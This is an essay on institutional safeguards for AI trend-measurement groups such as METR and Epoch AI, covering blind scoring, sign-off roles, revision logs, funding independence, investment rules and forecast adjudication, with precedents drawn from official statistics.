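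Setting rules in advance matters more for some newer measurements because they depend on human opinion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included a task in which METR researchers scored new evaluations designed by AI models and considered none of them useful. The researchers may well be right, but people who expect AI to lack judgement could mark its work down without meaning to. Having them score a mix of AI and human designs, without knowing which were which, would guard against this.

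### Two signatures and a better log

At the Bank of England, the head of statistics can authorise releases without consulting the economists who use the data. An AI trend group could similarly put one senior person in charge of approving measurements and another in charge of forecasts. At present, a group may combine the two in one report. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and immediately described the result as "on-trend". Although this only compares the result with past ones, readers could easily take it as endorsing the extrapolation.

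A small group may have trouble finding two suitable people. Researchers who understand a test well enough to rule on a disputed run are likely to have views about the trend, and some have already published forecasts when they join. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, who is now on METR's technical staff, used METR's data in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) to calculate that the time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

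Keeping such people away from measurement altogether would be wasteful. METR could bar them only from ruling on disputed runs that measure a quantity they have forecast. It could also link each sign-off to the signer's published forecasts, so readers know which result the signer expected.

A revision log is cheaper, but it has to separate the causes of each change. One more column in a log would have told readers why Epoch AI raised GPT-6 Astra's capability score by three points. After several years of entries, an outsider could fit this equation:

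revision = constant + b × (forecast − first estimate) + error

If b is positive, revisions tend to move towards the forecast. A value of 0.5 would mean they typically close half the gap. That would justify a closer look but not prove bias. The equation needs many separate revisions to be informative. METR's January 2026 update changed the estimates for 14 models at once, but the new estimates shared the same new tasks, so the changes provide much less evidence than 14 independent ones would.

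### Funding with less influence

Andreas Georgiou, the former head of Greece's statistical authority, has a detailed plan to stop politicians from using money to influence statisticians. In *How to fund official statistics production to support statistical principles and ethics*, he argues that a funder has more influence when it sets the budget shortly before the work begins and when it controls how the statisticians spend the money.

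Under the plan, parliament would approve a six- to eight-year budget starting five years after the vote. If elections take place every four years, at least one would take place before the budget began, so a government could not easily reward the office for flattering figures. A trust fund would hold the money, which would come from fixed government transfers and a small share of an existing tax, such as 0.15% of value-added tax receipts. Each year, a committee of representatives from parliament, government, unions, business, science, civil society and international organisations would pay the office a lump sum from the fund. The office would then control its own spending, subject to published audits.

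Georgiou's precedent is the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American body that funds comparisons of medical treatments. Congress sets its Treasury transfers ten years ahead, and health insurers pay it a fee of less than $3 per insured person. Georgiou argues that voters could still change what the state does, because a new government could pass a law to start or stop a statistical series. It would have to do so openly instead of quietly cutting the budget.

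The plan also forbids the office's staff from doing non-statistical work. Georgiou does not say whether forecasting counts as non-statistical work. If it does, the rule would end the forecasts at France's INSEE and Statistics Norway.

Epoch AI could benefit from this kind of distance because one donor, Coefficient Giving, supplies nearly all of its listed donations. A five-year delay would be far too long, because someone would have had to approve Epoch AI's 2026 budget in 2021, before the organisation existed. A donor could instead renew a three-year grant 18 months before it runs out and let a committee of data users choose which datasets the grant funds. Epoch AI would then be less likely to have a funding decision pending when it publishes an awkward result. The donor would lose some flexibility, which is a serious drawback when nobody knows what will be worth measuring in three years.

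*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies fund assessments without choosing their own assessors. Each company would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10–50 million at the cited spending levels of $19–100 billion a company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them between companies. Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, the energy company whose auditor overlooked signs of fraud while earning millions from it in consulting fees.

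A pooled fund could replace the contracts that Epoch AI now signs directly with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR might still refuse the money, since it would come from AI companies even if no single company controlled it. Pooling cannot remove interests the companies share. Because contributions would rise with spending on AI, assessors would earn more if the boom continued, much as Epoch AI gains when its AI shares rise. Fixed contributions would avoid that problem.

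The fund would also do little for trend data unless it had a wider purpose. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, should start it. The Forum describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, make methods more robust and add expertise. A ten-year record of chip shipments or benchmark scores would not obviously qualify as such an assessment.

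### Shares, bets and new jobs

The AI news site Transformer has rules on personal investments that a trend group could copy with few changes. The site limits which AI stocks and funds its staff may own and bars them from betting on the share prices of companies it covers. Reporters with a significant conflict, such as a spouse at an AI company, may not cover that company directly, but they may write about its competitors if the article discloses the conflict. Freelancers only need to tell their editor about possible conflicts. Transformer's main funder is also Coefficient Giving, so a group can adopt such rules without losing that donor's support.

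A trend group would need to extend the restrictions to prediction markets, where its staff may have inside knowledge. The simplest rule would ban staff from betting money on anything the group measures, but could still let them publish forecasts of those quantities with nothing at stake. The restrictions should also cover the organisation's own portfolio. Otherwise, Epoch AI's staff could follow them while their employer continued to own AI shares.

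A ban on staff owning shares in AI companies would make recruitment harder. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave these companies often cannot sell their shares for some time. A group that refused to hire them would miss out on people who know how the models work. It could instead hire them but keep them off assessments of their former employer until they have sold their shares.

The opposite move, from evaluator to company, is harder to control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends cooling-off periods in both directions. A researcher whose most likely next employers are AI companies could lose serious income in even six months. The group might have to pay for that time, and a small nonprofit could not afford it often.

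### Who decides whether a forecast came true

The Dutch forecaster CPB can check its growth forecasts against another agency's figures. METR cannot easily do the same for forecasts of the time horizon, because it produces the main measurement itself. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that at a workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, criticised how AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". A trend group that checks its forecasts against its own benchmark has a milder form of the same problem.

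Outsiders already judge forecasts informally, sometimes very soon after a result appears. When tdo (2025) posted METR's figures for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, a reader replied that the model's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against a faster-than-exponential curve from the *AI 2027* scenario. The curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. METR later raised GPT-5's 50% time horizon by 55%. A similar increase in the 80% figure would still have left it far below four hours, but a revision of that size could easily change the verdict when a result is closer to the forecast.

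Forecasters should therefore state which test version counts, or score each forecast against both the first published result and the latest one. An outside referee could handle disputes. If four runs decide whether a model reached 40%, the referee would only need to read four records, which might take an afternoon. The group would have to show the referee some private tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

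### Do existing standards cover forecasts?

The standards that AI evaluators are starting to write offer little guidance on forecasting. The International Network's guidance covers how to choose and run automated tests, but it leaves the interpretation of results out of scope and gives no rules for forecasting. The eight design principles in *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, do not cover forecasts of AI progress either, although the paper's authors include three METR staff and Epoch AI's director. The paper is mainly about whether companies' safety and security claims are true.

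One of their ideas would suit forecasts well. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to expire automatically when a key assumption stops holding. Under that rule, a forecast that used METR's old time-horizon estimates would have expired in January 2026, when METR replaced them. Its author would have had to recalculate or withdraw it.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government that already has a statistics code, but it is unclear whether its *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows that code. The Institute could clarify this in a short public statement. If the report counted as official statistics, the Institute would need a release calendar and a senior statistician's approval. Otherwise, it could still adopt the code's principles voluntarily.

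Enforcement is even less developed. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that the field lacks shared definitions of independence and conflict of interest, so each evaluator's credibility depends on its reputation. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees company auditors. Demand for outside checks seems to be growing. Anthropic says it signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

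Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that talk of auditing may be premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal newsletter post). This is a good reason not to let a regulator dictate the content of tests, but a weaker objection to rules about release dates, version numbers and conflicts of interest, which a group can follow while its methods are changing. A regulator would still be a burden, since one full-time compliance officer would add about 3% to the technical and operations staff that METR lists.

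### Two organisations or one with a firewall

The most complete solution would be to split the organisation, with METR keeping the tests and a new group taking over the forecasts. METR's staff would then no longer decide whether their own organisation's predictions had come true. But the new group would need people who understand the tests, and many of those people work at METR. Thomas Kwa's warnings about the limits of the time horizon were useful partly because Kwa had helped to develop it.

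A split would also do little to reduce pressure from donors or AI companies. Both organisations might depend on the same funder, which could reward whichever one's message it preferred. OpenAI would still decide who could test its models before launch. For AI trend groups, these pressures seem at least as serious as the temptation to defend an old forecast.

An internal firewall costs less, but outsiders cannot see whether staff respect it. METR already limits who can see the outputs of unreleased models (METR, 2026), so it has some of the necessary systems. But in an office of a few dozen people, forecasters will probably hear when a result is surprising. The firewall should therefore focus on who chooses new tasks, rules on disputed runs and sets the release date, because these decisions leave a record. The group could publish those records some months later.

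I think the firewall suits groups of this size better than a split. A split would make more sense if forecasts became a major source of income, because the forecasters would then have more reason to want particular figures and more power within the organisation. Epoch AI's private work for investment firms is a small step in that direction.

### Could open data and rivals do the job?

Perhaps neither arrangement is necessary. If anyone can download METR's results and fit a different curve, and several groups test the same models, someone should soon catch a biased figure. Critics exposed the International Energy Agency's poor solar projections by plotting them against the agency's own data, and they needed no firewall inside the agency to do so. Cotra similarly wants evidence about AI risk to be public, so that people do not have to rely on evaluators' private judgement.

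Open data are useful in disputes about analysis, such as which years to include in a trend. They help less with earlier decisions about which tasks to create, which models to test and when to publish. Evaluators also have good reasons to keep some material private. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, calls for enough disclosure to let others replicate an evaluation where feasible. But AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) notes that the Canadian guidance allows evaluators to withhold sensitive datasets, partly to stop them from leaking into AI training.

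Rival groups could find problems that open data would not reveal, if they measure independently. The International Network's guidance could weaken that independence by advising evaluators to check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published results, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch broken software, but it means evaluators will search for mistakes when their results differ from OpenAI's and may stop looking when they agree. If every group does this, their figures could converge on the company's and look like independent confirmation.

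Two groups could reduce this risk by testing the same model separately and publishing on an agreed day, without seeing each other's results first. They would also need to check for errors before looking at the company's own score. Members of the US Crop Reporting Board were making their estimates separately by 1907.
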